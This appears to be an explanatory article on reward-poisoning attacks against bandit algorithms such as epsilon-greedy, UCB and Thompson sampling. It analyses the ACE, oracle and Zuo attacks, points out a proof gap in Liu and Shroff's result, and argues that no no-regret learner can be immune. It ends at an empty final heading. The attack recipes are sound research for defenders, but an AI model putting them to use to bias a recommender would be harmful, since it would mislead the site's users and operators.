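# Whether any bandit algorithm can be immune to adaptive online data poisoning

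## Bandit learning and an attacker who alters the rewards

A bandit algorithm is a computer program that repeatedly chooses among a fixed set of options, observes the reward from each choice, and uses it to make later choices. Websites use such programs to pick headlines, advertisements and recommendations. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A player faces a row of machines that look alike but pay differently, and has to find the best one while spending coins on all of them. W. R. Thompson posed the problem in 1933 with medical trials in mind, where the options are treatments and each choice affects a patient.

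Data poisoning is the deliberate alteration of the data from which a program learns. A bandit algorithm collects its own data, so a false reward affects which options it tries later and therefore what data it sees. Since 2018, researchers have studied how little tampering an attacker needs to exploit this loop and whether any algorithm can withstand such attacks.

### A news site choosing among articles

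Suppose a news site has K articles and room for one at the top of its page. When a visitor arrives, the site shows an article, and the visitor either clicks (reward 1) or does not (reward 0). The textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) opens with this example. Each article is an arm, showing it is pulling the arm, and each visitor is a round. The number of rounds, T, is the horizon. Each arm has a mean reward, here the probability that a random visitor clicks on that article, which the site does not know. The basic model assumes that these probabilities stay fixed and that visitors behave independently of one another, which is a simplification, since news goes stale.

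The site observes only how a visitor responds to the article it shows, not how the same visitor would have responded to another. It therefore has to divide its visitors between exploration, which means showing articles it has little data on, and exploitation, which means showing the article that has done best so far.

Real systems work this way. *A Batched Multi-Armed Bandit Approach to News Headline Testing* (2019) treats the headline variants that editors write for an article as arms and clicks as rewards. Versions that also use the visitor's known characteristics are more widely used. In *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, Foster and Rakhlin (2023) list documented deployments of one such method and its exploration rule at Uber, Adyen and Expedia.

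The standard measure of how well an algorithm does is regret, the reward it loses over T rounds compared with always pulling the best arm. Write μ* for the mean reward of the best arm and μ_a for that of arm a. The difference Δ_a = μ* − μ_a is the gap of arm a. If N_a(T) is the number of times the algorithm pulls arm a in T rounds, then

R(T) = Σ_a Δ_a · E[N_a(T)],

the sum over all arms of the gap times the expected number of pulls. Take two articles with click rates of 5% and 3%. The gap is 0.02. A site that alternates between them forever shows the worse one to half of its visitors, and after a million visitors it has lost 10,000 clicks; after ten million, 100,000. That is regret proportional to T, or linear regret, and it means the site never really learns.

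A good algorithm has regret of order log T or √T. When traffic grows from one million visitors to ten million, log T grows by a sixth and √T roughly triples, so the loss per visitor shrinks towards zero in both cases. No algorithm can do much better. Telling apart two arms whose means differ by Δ takes on the order of 1/Δ² pulls, and each pull of the worse arm adds Δ to the regret, for a total of about 1/Δ. The logarithm enters because the chance of a wrong choice must shrink as the horizon grows. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012), in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, prove a matching lower bound of order log T for click-or-no-click rewards, which covers every algorithm that does reasonably well in all such environments. The √T rate applies in the worst case, where the gap is around √(K/T) for K arms, which is too small to detect quickly but still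 large enough to matter. Slivkins proves that every algorithm has regret of at least order √(KT) in some environment.

Two more terms follow from this. Clean regret is the regret of an algorithm when nobody attacks it. A no-regret learner is an algorithm whose clean regret is o(T), a vanishing share of T, in every environment of the class for which its designer built it. ("Learner" is the usual word for the algorithm once an attacker enters the picture.)

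### Four standard algorithms

Always showing the article with the highest click rate so far can lead to linear regret. *A survey on multi-player bandits* (2022) explains that the best arm may do badly on its first pull and never get a second. An article with a true click rate of 5% will get no click on its first display 95% of the time.

Epsilon-greedy fixes this by picking an arm uniformly at random with probability ε_t in round t, and otherwise pulling the arm with the highest average reward so far. The probability has to shrink over time. With two articles and ε_t fixed at 0.1, the site keeps showing the worse article to at least one visitor in twenty on average. If ε_t falls in proportion to 1/t, regret can be of order log T, but the designer needs a good lower bound on the smallest gap to set the constant. Slivkins gives a slower schedule, roughly t^(−1/3), that doesn't require this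 bound but has regret of about T^(2/3).

UCB, short for upper confidence bound, uses no coin. For rewards between 0 and 1 it gives each arm the index

average reward of arm a so far + √(2 ln t / N_a),

where N_a counts the pulls of arm a up to now, and it pulls the arm with the highest index. (For noisier rewards the constant changes with the noise.) The second term is large for arms with few pulls. Say article A has 40 clicks from 1,000 displays and article B has 3 clicks from 50. Their averages are 0.04 and 0.06, but their indices are about 0.16 and 0.59, so UCB shows B, mostly because it has so little data on it. An arm can earn its next pull by being good or by being unfamiliar. UCB has regret of order log T for fixed gaps and of order √(KT log T) in the worst case.

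Thompson sampling, from the 1933 paper, keeps a probability distribution over each arm's unknown mean. For clicks, an arm with S clicks and F displays without a click gets the Beta(S+1, F+1) distribution, a bell-like curve between 0 and 1 that narrows as data comes in. Each round, the algorithm draws one number from every arm's distribution and pulls the arm with the highest draw. Article B above has a wide distribution, so its draw is sometimes very high and it gets shown. Agrawal and Goyal (2012), in *Further Optimal Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling*, proved regret bounds of order log T for fixed gaps and √(KT log T) in the worst case, about the same as UCB.

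Exp3 does not assume that each arm has a fixed mean reward. It keeps a running total L_a of estimated losses for each arm, where a loss is 1 minus the reward, and pulls arm a with probability proportional to exp(−ηL_a), where η is a small step size. After each pull, it divides the observed loss by the probability of having chosen that arm and adds the result to that arm's total only. The division compensates for how rarely some arms are pulled, so the estimate equals the true loss on average. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi prove that, over T pulls of K arms, Exp3's expected shortfall against the best single arm is at most √(2TK ln K) for any sequence of rewards, even one that an adversary has fixed in advance.

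Thompson sampling and Exp3 randomise in every round, while epsilon-greedy randomises in a share of rounds that shrinks over time. UCB always makes the same choice from the same history, except when there are ties. Whether randomising helps against an attacker depends on when the attacker acts.

### The attacker's place in the loop

*Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Ma and colleagues, 2018) models an attacker who sits between the environment and the learner. Each round runs as follows.

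1. The learner pulls an arm a_t.
2. The world draws a reward r_t from that arm's distribution.
3. The attacker sees both a_t and r_t and chooses an alteration α_t, which may be zero.
4. The learner receives r_t + α_t, takes it for the real reward, and updates.

The attacker picks an inferior arm in advance as the target and wants the learner to pull it. Neither the attacker nor the learner knows the mean rewards at the start. On the news site, the target might be an article that promotes someone's politics, and the attacker tries to make it look like the readers' favorite.

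Jun and colleagues point out that an attacker could get into that position because large sites split these systems into modules. One module selects the article, another collects the clicks, and a third updates the algorithm, so someone with access to the connections between them can see the choice and the click before they reach the algorithm. *Robust Thompson Sampling Algorithms Against Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2024) describes a route that needs less access, in which a malicious user sees the recommendation and then decides what feedback to give. This route is less powerful because a user can only click or not click, whereas the protocol lets α_t be any number. Jun and colleagues note that bounded or discrete rewards need a separate analysis.

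*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) lists earlier attacks that falsify the context (what the system knows about the visitor) or replace the learner's chosen action with another. The 2019 claim concerns only attacks on rewards.

### Cost, success and immunity

The attack cost is the sum of the absolute alterations, Σ|α_t|. Erasing one click adds 1 to the cost, and leaving a reward unchanged adds 0. The cost is a proxy for both the attacker's effort and the risk of detection, since an attacker who rewrites every record is easy to notice.

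An attack succeeds if the learner pulls the target arm in T − o(T) rounds, meaning all but a vanishing share, and the attack cost is also o(T). In a simulation by Jun and colleagues, an attack on epsilon-greedy with two arms made the learner pull the inferior arm in 9,994 of 10,000 rounds, compared with 6 without the attack. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Liu and Shroff, 2019) first describes the attacker's goal by a weaker standard, a number of target pulls proportional to T, which a third of all rounds would satisfy, but uses T − o(T) when proving its result. An attack that meets either standard gives the learner linear regret.

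They do not define "immune", but a definition that fits their argument is a no-regret learner on which no attack of o(T) cost can impose regret proportional to T. *Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (2020) uses "robust" in much the same way, for an algorithm whose regret stays sublinear under attack.

Without the no-regret requirement, a site could meet that definition by ignoring clicks and rotating its articles. False clicks can't change what such a site shows, but it never learns which articles readers prefer, so its regret grows linearly from the first day. The question is whether an algorithm can learn from rewards and still be safe from false ones.

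The o(T) limit on the attacker's budget also matters. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, an attacker with a budget of T can rewrite every one of them, leaving no information about the true rewards in the data, and no algorithm could succeed. But o(T) still covers a wide range of budgets, including log T, √T and even T/log T. A learner can therefore fail the test for immunity and still perform well against an attacker with a small enough budget.

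Regret here counts true rewards, the clicks that real readers made or would have made. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks*, also define regret using the rewards before any alteration. If regret instead counted the rewards the learner received, a poisoned learner may appear to do very well, because the attacker makes the target arm seem the best. For a site that wants readers, true rewards are the sensible measure. The choice matters for algorithms such as Exp3, whose guarantees apply to the rewards they receive.

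### Online, offline and "adaptive"

The attack described so far is online, meaning the attacker decides on each alteration during the round, cannot undo it, and does not know future rewards. An offline attacker alters a stored batch of data. Liu and Shroff illustrate the difference with the news site. Suppose the site shows articles all day under a fixed rule, logs the clicks, and updates its algorithm at night. An attacker who gains access to the log in the evening can examine the whole day's clicks and compute the smallest set of changes that will make the algorithm favour the target article the next morning.

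Choosing the alterations is a tractable optimisation problem for epsilon-greedy, UCB and Thompson sampling. In Liu and Shroff's 1,000 simulated trials, with five arms and batches of 1,000 rounds, every attack worked. The alterations were less than 10% of the size of the original rewards for epsilon-greedy, less than 2% for UCB and less than 5% for Thompson sampling. This is a narrower result than a successful online attack, because the attacker aimed only to control the next choice after the update, with high probability, and had to know which algorithm the site was running.

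The online attacker sees less but can respond, and is therefore called "adaptive", a word that often causes confusion because it has two meanings. It can mean that the attacker reacts to the data as they arrive, altering each reward in light of the arms and rewards seen so far. It can also mean that the attacker knows how the learner works and has designed the attack around that, which is how people who test security defences often use the word. The attacker in *Robust Thompson Sampling Algorithms Against Reward Poisoning Attacks* is adaptive in both senses, and has full knowledge of the environment as well as the learner's algorithm. Jun and colleagues' attacker is also adaptive in both senses but doesn't know the mean rewards. They designed one attack for epsilon-greedy and another for UCB.

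Liu and Shroff's attacker reacts to the data and knows nothing about the algorithm. The attacker observes the true rewards and adjusts the size of the alterations while learning how good each arm is. On the news site, this would be an intruder who can watch and edit the click stream but doesn't know what software processes it.

*Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme, 2018) uses "adaptive" for a much weaker adversary, one that reacts to earlier rounds but must choose the false rewards before the learner draws its arm. Wang and colleagues mention an older vocabulary in which an adversary who moves after seeing the learner's choice is "adaptive-offline", although the attack is online in every sense used above.

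In 2019, Liu and Shroff described an attack that works without knowledge of the bandit algorithm and alters the rewards by a total of only order log T. They concluded from it that no robust bandit algorithm "can be immune to the adaptive online attack". The question is whether that is true, and for which learners.

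## An attack that needs no knowledge of the algorithm

Liu and Shroff's attack grew out of a simpler one by Jun and colleagues. They called it the oracle attack, because the attacker has to know the mean reward of every arm. The attacker never touches the target arm's rewards. When the learner pulls some other arm i, the attacker subtracts

max(μ_i − μ_target + ξ, 0)

from the reward before it reaches the learner. Here ξ is a small positive margin that the attacker chooses. If an arm is already worse than the target by more than ξ, its rewards need no change.

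In a two-armed example, the mean rewards are 1 and 0, and the attacker's target is the worse arm. To make the target look better by a margin of 0.1, the attacker subtracts 1.1 from the reward whenever the learner pulls the better arm. The learner then receives about −0.1 on average from the better arm and about 0 from the target, so the target appears best by 0.1, a difference called the poisoned gap.

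Suppose the learner's regret in this poisoned problem is at most C log T. Each pull of the better arm adds 0.1 to that regret, so the learner pulls it at most 10C log T times and pulls the target the rest of the time. The attacker changes the reward by 1.1 on each pull of the better arm and leaves the other rewards alone, so the attack cost is also of order log T. Jun and colleagues prove this for every learner, assuming only that its regret is of order log T. The oracle attack therefore needs no knowledge of the algorithm, but it does need the arms' mean rewards, which a real attacker doesn't have.

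Lowering the other arms' rewards requires little total change because the learner soon stops pulling those arms. The attacker could create the same poisoned gap by adding 1.1 to every reward from the target, but the attack only succeeds if the learner pulls the target in almost every round. Over 100,000 rounds, the additions would total about 110,000, which is more than the learner itself loses.

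This reasoning applies to an attacker who alters rewards as they arrive. *Beyond Reward Suppression* (Zeng, Poon and colleagues, 2026) shows that an attacker who can only plant false records before the learner starts sometimes has to promote the option it wants chosen in order to keep the attack small. Sellers who buy fake reviews also usually promote their own product.

### Guessing the gap

An attacker who doesn't know the arms' mean rewards could subtract a constant A from every reward that doesn't come from the target arm. Jun and colleagues show that this works if and only if A is larger than the biggest gap between the target and any better arm. They tested it on epsilon-greedy and UCB for 10,000 rounds with a true gap of 1. With A = 1.2, the better arm looked worse than the target by 0.2, and the learner pulled the target almost every time. With A = 0.8, the better arm still looked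 better by 0.2. The learner then keeps pulling it, and the attack fails even though the attacker subtracts 0.8 each time.

A very large guess is safe but wasteful. If the true gap is 1 and the attacker subtracts 50, the attack succeeds at a much higher price per pull than necessary. (A large change does make the learner give up on the arm sooner, which turns out to be useful against some algorithms.)

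Jun and colleagues' attacks on epsilon-greedy and UCB avoid the problem by estimating the gap as they go, but both rely on knowing how the algorithm ranks its arms. The attack on epsilon-greedy keeps every other arm's average a little below the target's. The attack on UCB keeps those averages lower by a further fixed margin, Δ₀, to outweigh the bonus UCB gives to arms with few pulls. Liu and Shroff wanted an attack that did not need this knowledge.

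### How ACE works

ACE, short for "adaptive attack by constant estimation", is the oracle attack with the true gap replaced by a conservative estimate.

The attacker keeps a running average, m_a, of the true rewards from each arm a. N_a is the number of times arm a has been pulled so far. The learner also keeps averages, but they include the false rewards.

An average of a few rewards can be well off the true mean, so the attacker also needs a margin of error. After n pulls of an arm, ACE uses the confidence width

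β(n) = √( (2σ²/n) · ln(π²Kn²/(3δ)) ),

where K is the number of arms, σ is the noise level of the rewards and δ is a failure probability that the attacker picks. The formula comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average of n noisy observations strays from its mean. The attacker needs the bound to hold for every arm and after every number of pulls, so each average gets its own small share of δ, equal to 6δ/(π²Kn²). Because the sum of 1/n² over all n is π²/6, the shares add up to δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, then, every average stays within β(n) of the true mean for the whole attack.

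When the learner pulls an arm a other than the target, the attacker subtracts

max( m_a − m_target + β(N_a) + β(N_target), 0 ).

This is the largest gap still plausible given the data. As long as the confidence widths hold, it exceeds the true gap, so the poisoned arm's mean is lower than the target arm's.

Suppose K = 2, σ = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and the true gap is 1. The learner has pulled the better arm 100 times and the target arm 10,000 times, so β(100) is about 0.053 and β(10,000) is about 0.007. If the attacker's averages are exactly right, the change is 1 + 0.053 + 0.007, or about 1.06. An attacker who knew the means could get the same effect with any change slightly above 1, so not knowing them makes the change about 6% larger at this stage. The difference is greater early on, because after a single pull of each arm both widths are about 0.31 and the change is about 1.62.

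Liu and Shroff's Theorem 4 states what the attack achieves. It assumes that the learner has regret of order log T with probability at least 1 − δ, for some δ below one half. The conclusion is that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, the learner pulls the target in T − o(T) rounds and the attack cost is at most of order

Σ ( max(μ_a − μ_target, 0) + 4β(1) ) · log T,

where the sum runs over all arms except the target. The first term is what the oracle attack would pay, leaving out its margin, and 4β(1) is the most that estimation error can add to any one change. With δ = 0.05 the guarantee holds with probability at least 90%.

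ACE still requires the attacker to know σ, or an upper bound on it, because β(n) depends on σ. The noise must be sub-Gaussian, meaning that extreme values are no more common than under a normal distribution of comparable spread. The attacker must also be free to subtract any amount, which rules out rewards that can only be 0 or 1.

### A gap in the proof

Liu and Shroff prove Theorem 4 in their Appendix B.2. The first part, which is sound, shows that each change exceeds the true gap and that its size is bounded. The second part has to show that the learner pulls the other arms only about log T times. For this they cite their proof for the constant attack, which relies on the poisoned arms having fixed means, so that the learner faces an ordinary bandit problem and the learner's log T guarantee applies.

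Under ACE, the gap between the poisoned means shrinks towards zero as the attacker's estimates improve, at a rate that depends on which arms the learner has pulled. In the worked example, the better arm's poisoned mean is about 0.62 below the target's after one pull of each arm and about 0.06 below it after 100 pulls of one arm and 10,000 of the other. It would be about 0.014 below after 10,000 pulls of each.

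This causes two problems. First, a regret bound of order log T is guaranteed only for environments with fixed means, so it doesn't apply to this one. Garcelon, Tarbouriech and colleagues (2020) raise this objection to ACE in *Adversarial Attacks on Linear Contextual Bandits*. Second, even if the learner's regret were of order log T, converting it into a bound on pulls requires dividing by the poisoned gap, which no longer has a fixed lower bound.

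It is worth checking whether this matters in practice or is only a missing line in a proof. UCB is a good test, because its bonus shrinks at nearly the same rate as ACE's widths. When n is large, β(n) is about 2σ√(ln n / n). The learner's average for the better arm includes all the earlier rewards, which the attacker lowered by more, so after n pulls that average is about 2β(n), or 4σ√(ln n / n), below the target's. The version of UCB in both papers adds a bonus of 3σ√(ln t / n). Both quantities fall as 1/√n, so pulling the arm more often does not settle which is larger. UCB goes back to the better arm for as long as

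3√(ln t) > 4√(ln n),

which means until n reaches about t^(9/16). So the learner pulls the better arm roughly T^(9/16) times. That is still a vanishing share of T, and the attack succeeds, but the cost eventually grows much faster than log T.

With a wider bonus the attack does worse. Take a UCB learner with a bonus of 12σ√(ln t / n). It explores more than it needs to, but its regret is still of order log T when the means are fixed. Let n be its pulls of the better arm and m its pulls of the target. Now the target's own bonus and width matter too, and the two arms balance when

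12(1/√n − 1/√m) = 4(1/√n + 1/√m),

which gives m = 4n. The learner settles into pulling the better arm in about one round out of five, forever. It suffers linear regret, but the attacker's cost is linear as well, so this is not a successful attack. (Both calculations ignore the random error in the averages, which is smaller than the other terms by a factor of about √(ln n).) Theorem 4 therefore can't hold as printed for every learner with regret of order log T.

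### What a fixed margin repairs

One fix is to restore the margin from the oracle attack by subtracting a further ξ each time. The poisoned gap then never falls below ξ, as long as the confidence widths hold. This is enough against UCB, because the learner stops returning to the better arm once that arm's bonus drops below ξ. For a bonus of 3σ√(ln t / n), that happens after about 9σ² ln T / ξ² pulls, or about 104 pulls when σ and ξ are both 0.1 and there are 100,000 rounds. The learner with the wide bonus would need about 1,660 pulls, and this count also grows as log T. Jun and colleagues' attack on UCB already includes such a margin, called Δ₀, and their bound on the number of pulls has the same form.

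Even with a fixed margin, though, the arms' means can move, and some good algorithms depend on fixed means. *Tsallis-INF* (Zimmert and Seldin, 2018) studies environments in which the gaps between arms stay constant but the means move, possibly in response to the learner's past choices. In one experiment, UCB1 (a standard version of UCB) and Thompson sampling had almost linear regret, even though the same arm was best throughout. The paper's algorithm, also called Tsallis-INF, still had regret of order log T.

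Their example shows that log T regret when means are fixed does not imply log T regret when gaps are fixed. It does not show that ACE with a margin fails, because the means of all the arms can move in the example, whereas ACE leaves the target's rewards alone. Someone who wants to use ACE with a margin has to check each algorithm separately. The short calculation above does this for UCB. For Tsallis-INF, Zimmert and Seldin's theorem also covers gaps that move but stay above a fixed level, provided losses lie between 0 and 1.

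*Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification* (Rangi, Xu and colleagues, 2021) analyses a variant of ACE that subtracts twice the estimated gap. An arm that was better than the target by 1 then looks worse by at least 1, so the poisoned gap no longer shrinks to zero unless the two arms were equal before the attack. The proof applies the regret bound for fixed means to means that still change, the same step that fails in Liu and Shroff's proof.

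They also have a cruder attack that avoids the problem. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the attacker can replace every reward from a non-target arm with 0. Those arms then have a fixed mean of 0 and the target keeps its own mean, so the learner faces an ordinary bandit problem and the log T guarantee applies. The proof takes only a few lines. Garcelon and colleagues use a similar attack on systems that use information about each visitor, but they replace the rewards with random noise around zero, which looks more natural than a row of identical zeros.

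The attacker needs no estimates, only a number that is certainly below the target's mean. If rewards are clicks, 0 works as long as some readers click on the target. The drawbacks are that the attacker removes the whole reward instead of just the gap, and that the poisoned gap is only as large as the target's mean.

On the news site from earlier, with click rates of 5% and 3%, the attacker would erase every click on the better article. Under the standard UCB formula for rewards between 0 and 1, the site would show that article to roughly 22,000 of its first million visitors and the worse article to the rest, and the attacker would erase about 1,100 clicks. So for bounded rewards, there is a proven attack that works on any learner with log T regret. ACE was meant to do the same for unbounded rewards, with smaller changes to each reward, but there the argument has to be made separately for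 each algorithm.

### What happened in simulation

Liu and Shroff tested ACE on epsilon-greedy, UCB and Thompson sampling. Each bandit had two arms, with means Δ and 0, and the attack targeted the arm with mean 0. The noise was normal with σ = 0.1, δ was 0.05, and each run lasted 100,000 rounds. They ran 100 trials with different values of Δ and compared ACE with Jun and colleagues' two attacks.

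ACE made each of the three algorithms pull the target arm a number of times that grew linearly with time. The total change it made to the rewards was small compared with the learner's loss and rose with Δ, since hiding a larger gap takes a larger change. Against epsilon-greedy, ACE changed the rewards slightly more than the attack designed for that algorithm did. Against UCB, it changed them much more than the specialised attack did, and more than it had against the other two algorithms.

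Liu and Shroff's explanation is that epsilon-greedy and Thompson sampling settle on the apparent best arm quickly, while UCB keeps exploring. Much of this difference comes from ACE's vanishing margin. Epsilon-greedy only checks which average is highest, so a tiny poisoned gap is usually enough to keep it on the target. UCB compares the gap with its exploration bonus, and under ACE the two shrink together. The specialised attack keeps a fixed margin, which Liu and Shroff set equal to σ, so UCB gives up on the other arms sooner.

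The paper presents the results as confirming the log T cost in Theorem 4. But simulations of three algorithms at one horizon can't establish a claim about every algorithm, and none of the three had a bonus wide enough to make ACE fail. The simulations do show that ACE works on the standard algorithms with ordinary settings, which may be all an attacker needs.

Jun and colleagues had run their attack on UCB for much longer, with 10 million rounds in each of 100 trials. In the run they describe, UCB pulled the inferior arm in all but two rounds, compared with 156 rounds without the attack. Most of the total change to the rewards came near the start, when a few large reductions pushed the better arm's average so low that UCB did not pull it for a long time.

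### Cheaper attacks on known algorithms

That pattern suggests that an attacker who knows the algorithm can save money by making a few very large changes. Zuo (2020), in *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on Stochastic Bandits and Defenses with Smoothed Responses*, worked out how far this goes. Against UCB, the attacker lowers the average of the pulled arm until it is below the target's average by at least

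2β(N_target) + 3σ·exp(N_a).

The second term grows exponentially with the number of times the learner has pulled arm a. The UCB bonus is at most 3σ√(ln t), so the learner cannot return to the arm once exp(N_a) is larger than √(ln t). This happens after about ½ ln ln t pulls, rounded up, which is two pulls for a million rounds and three for 10^100 rounds.

With so few pulls, one or two large changes to the rewards make up most of the attack's total change. Each must be at least as large as the true gap plus the largest bonus UCB will ever give the arm, which grows as √(log T). The total change is therefore of order √(log T), ignoring much smaller factors, compared with log T for Jun and colleagues' attack. A similar attack on Thompson sampling requires a total change of the same order.

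Zuo simulated these attacks over a million rounds with two arms. The costs for a true gap of 1 were as follows.

| Noise σ | Jun and colleagues' attack on UCB | Zuo's attack on UCB | Zuo's attack on Thompson sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 129.4 | 2.4 | 13.9 |
| 1 | 241.7 | 15.9 | 19.7 |
| 2 | 367.6 | 30.7 | 25.0 |

The first row matches a rough estimate. One pull of the better arm has to cover a gap of 1 plus a bonus of 0.3 × √(ln 1,000,000) ≈ 1.1, or about 2.1 in total.

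Zuo also proved that no attacker can do much better. Against UCB with two arms and a long enough horizon, an attacker who changes the rewards by a total of less than Δ + 0.22σ√(ln T) − 1 will fail with probability 0.9, meaning the learner still pulls the better arm in more than one round out of 26. A similar lower bound holds for Thompson sampling.

Epsilon-greedy takes more corruption to attack than UCB or Thompson sampling, at least on the order of log T. Its random exploration does not depend on the rewards, so it keeps trying an arm about as often as planned however bad the arm looks, and the attacker has to hide the true reward each time. UCB and Thompson sampling choose an arm less often after bad results. This makes them efficient on uncorrupted data, but it also lets an attacker make them avoid an arm with one or two false rewards.

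An attacker who doesn't know which algorithm is running can't rely on any of this. *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* (2023) proves a lower bound on how much such an attacker must change the rewards in total when rewards need not have fixed means, and gives an attack that matches the bound.

Zuo's attack also relies on very large changes to individual rewards to keep its total change small. In the first row of the table, the attacker changes at most two rewards by a total of 2.4, so at least one changes by 1.2 or more, which is at least 12 times the noise level of 0.1. Someone plotting the rewards would notice a change that large. It isn't possible on a site that records clicks, because the most an attacker can do to a reward is turn a 1 into a 0.

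Rangi and colleagues show that if rewards must stay between 0 and 1, UCB pulls every arm at least ln(T/2) times once T is large enough, whatever the rewards are, so false rewards cannot make it stop pulling an arm after two pulls. They also prove that UCB keeps sublinear regret when the total change to the rewards is of smaller order than log T. Defeating UCB with bounded rewards therefore requires a total change of order log T, and overwriting rewards with zeros succeeds with a change of that order.

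## Why low regret itself makes a learner attackable

The proof that an attacker can succeed by overwriting rewards with zeros relies only on the algorithm's regret guarantee, which is the reason to use a bandit algorithm.

The general argument has four premises.

1. The learner knows the world only through the rewards it receives.
2. It has low regret in every environment of some class.
3. The attacked environment looks exactly like another member of that class.
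4. The attacker pays only when the learner pulls an arm other than the target.

A lot follows from Premise 1. A bandit algorithm is a rule that turns a history of arms and rewards into the next choice. If two copies of the same program run with the same random seed, one on a clean site and one on an attacked site, and both receive the same reward in every round, they pull the same arms forever. *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* applies this observation to an attacker who fixes in advance the reward each arm will appear to give in each round. Running a learner under such an attack is equivalent to running it in an environment that really gives those rewards. The learner's regret guarantee still holds, but for the false rewards.

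Premise 2 covers every problem in the class because the designer doesn't know which article is best, so the algorithm has to do well whichever one it is. Liu and Shroff call a learner with this property "uniformly good". The class depends on what the designer assumed when proving the guarantee, for example that every arm has a fixed mean and that rewards lie between 0 and 1.

Premise 3 is that the attacker can disguise the poisoned rewards as those of another environment the learner can handle. Replacing an arm's rewards with zeros, or subtracting the same amount from each of them, turns one problem with fixed means into another. ACE's alterations shrink over time, so they don't produce a problem with fixed means, and its proof fails at this point. In some problems where the arms' rewards depend on one another, the attacker has no disguise. But a learner that can handle more kinds of environment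 gives an attacker more of them to imitate.

Premise 4 keeps the attack cheap. A successful attack makes the learner pull the target in nearly every round, and those rounds are free.

Suppose that in the attacked environment the target is the best arm by at least g, the learner's regret is at most R, and the attacker changes each non-target reward by at most A. Each non-target pull adds at least g to the regret, so the learner makes at most R/g such pulls, and the attack cost is at most A·R/g. If R is o(T) and A and g stay fixed, the number of non-target pulls and the attack cost are both o(T), which is the definition of a successful attack.

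Jun and colleagues note that this reasoning applies to any learner with sublinear regret, although they write out the proof only for log T regret. Wang, Xu and Wang use the same reasoning for a related setting in *When Are Linear Stochastic Bandits Attackable?* (2021) and point out that it relies only on the definition of no regret.

### Two worlds that look the same

Theorem 4 of Bogunovic and colleagues' *Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* gives a particularly simple version of the argument. There are two arms and no noise, so each arm gives the same reward every time. The learner isn't told which of two possible environments it is in.

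| | Arm 1 pays | Arm 2 pays | Best arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| World A | 1/4 | 1/8 | Arm 1 |
| World B | 1/4 | 3/8 | Arm 2 |

In both worlds, each pull of the worse arm adds 1/8 to the regret. Suppose a learner guarantees clean regret of at most 1,000 over 1,000,000 rounds.

In World A, with no attacker, the learner can pull arm 2 at most 8,000 times, since 8,000 × 1/8 = 1,000.

In World B, an attacker wants the learner to pull arm 1. Whenever the learner pulls arm 2, the attacker lowers the reward by 1/4, from 3/8 to 1/8. The learner now receives 1/4 from arm 1 and 1/8 from arm 2, exactly as in World A, so it makes the same choices and pulls arm 2 at most 8,000 times. The attacker can continue until the last round while lowering rewards by at most 2,000 in total. The learner pulls arm 1 at least 992,000 times and loses 1/8 each time, so its regret is at least 124,000.

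More generally, if the clean regret is at most R and the gap is Δ, the attacker changes the rewards by at most 2R in total, and the regret under attack is at least ΔT − R. The 2R bound doesn't depend on Δ because the attacker lowers arm 2's reward by 2Δ per pull, turning its lead of Δ into a deficit of Δ, and the learner pulls arm 2 at most R/Δ times. The attacker can reduce the total change slightly by lowering arm 2's reward all the way to 0. With the original numbers, the learner then pulls arm 2 at most 4,000 times, and the total change is at most 1,500.

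If R is o(T), an attack cost of 2R is also o(T), while the regret under attack is proportional to T. So a no-regret learner for such problems can't be immune. This proof doesn't use ACE, so the gap in Liu and Shroff's proof doesn't affect the conclusion.

The theorem requires R to be at most T/16, which here is 62,500, the same as the expected regret of choosing arms by coin flip, since coin flipping picks the worse arm in about half of the rounds. So the theorem covers every learner that is guaranteed to do at least as well as coin flipping.

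The argument also works with noisy rewards. Suppose the rewards are clicks and the numbers in the table are click rates. The attacker erases each click on arm 2 with probability 2/3, which lowers the observed click rate from 3/8 to exactly 1/8. The learner again can't tell the two worlds apart, and the attack removes an average of 1/4 of a click per display, as before.

On the news site with click rates of 5% and 3%, the attacker erases four out of five clicks on the better article, so its rate appears to be 1%. If the site's clean regret is at most 1,000 clicks per million visitors, it shows the better article to at most 50,000 of them on average. The attacker then erases at most about 2,000 clicks, and the site loses at least 19,000.

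The printed proof by Bogunovic and colleagues has a small error. They study linear bandits, in which the learner knows a list of numbers describing each arm, and the arm's mean reward is a weighted sum of those numbers with unknown weights. Their proof gets from World A to World B by changing the numbers that describe arm 2, which the learner could notice. Changing the unknown weights instead fixes the error. For example, the arms can be described by (1/2, 0) and (0, 1/2), with weights (1/2, 1/4) in World A and (1/2, 3/4) in World B. The problem doesn't arise in an ordinary bandit problem, where the arms are only labels.

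### Better guarantees make attacks cheaper

To withstand an attacker with a budget of C in World B, the learner has to keep pulling arm 2 until that budget runs out. That takes more than 4C pulls, even though arm 2 looks worse from the rewards so far. In World A, where nobody is attacking, those rewards are true, and the same pulls add more than C/2 to the regret. So a learner that can withstand a budget of 2,000 must incur a regret of more than 1,000 in World A.

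A better regret guarantee on clean data therefore lowers the amount of tampering the learner can survive. *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* finds the same pattern for its attack. When the learner's regret over T rounds is of order T^α and the target's losses stay clear of the maximum, the number of non-target pulls and the total amount of tampering are both at most of order T^α. A lower α improves the learner's guarantee on clean data, but it also helps the attacker by lowering both of these bounds. Over a million rounds, lowering α from 2/3 to 1/2 reduces T^α from 10,000 to 1,000.

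The extreme case is a learner designed for noiseless rewards. It can pull each arm once and then stay with the better one, so its clean regret in either world is 1/8, however long it runs. In World B, an attacker can make it choose the wrong arm forever by changing a single reward by 1/4.

Wang, Zuo and colleagues show that for any learner with clean regret R_T, some attack with a cost of order R_T forces linear regret. This sets an upper limit on a learner's robustness, and many learners are much less robust than that. For example, the cost of Zuo's attack on UCB grows more slowly than UCB's clean regret.

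### Learners that ignore their rewards

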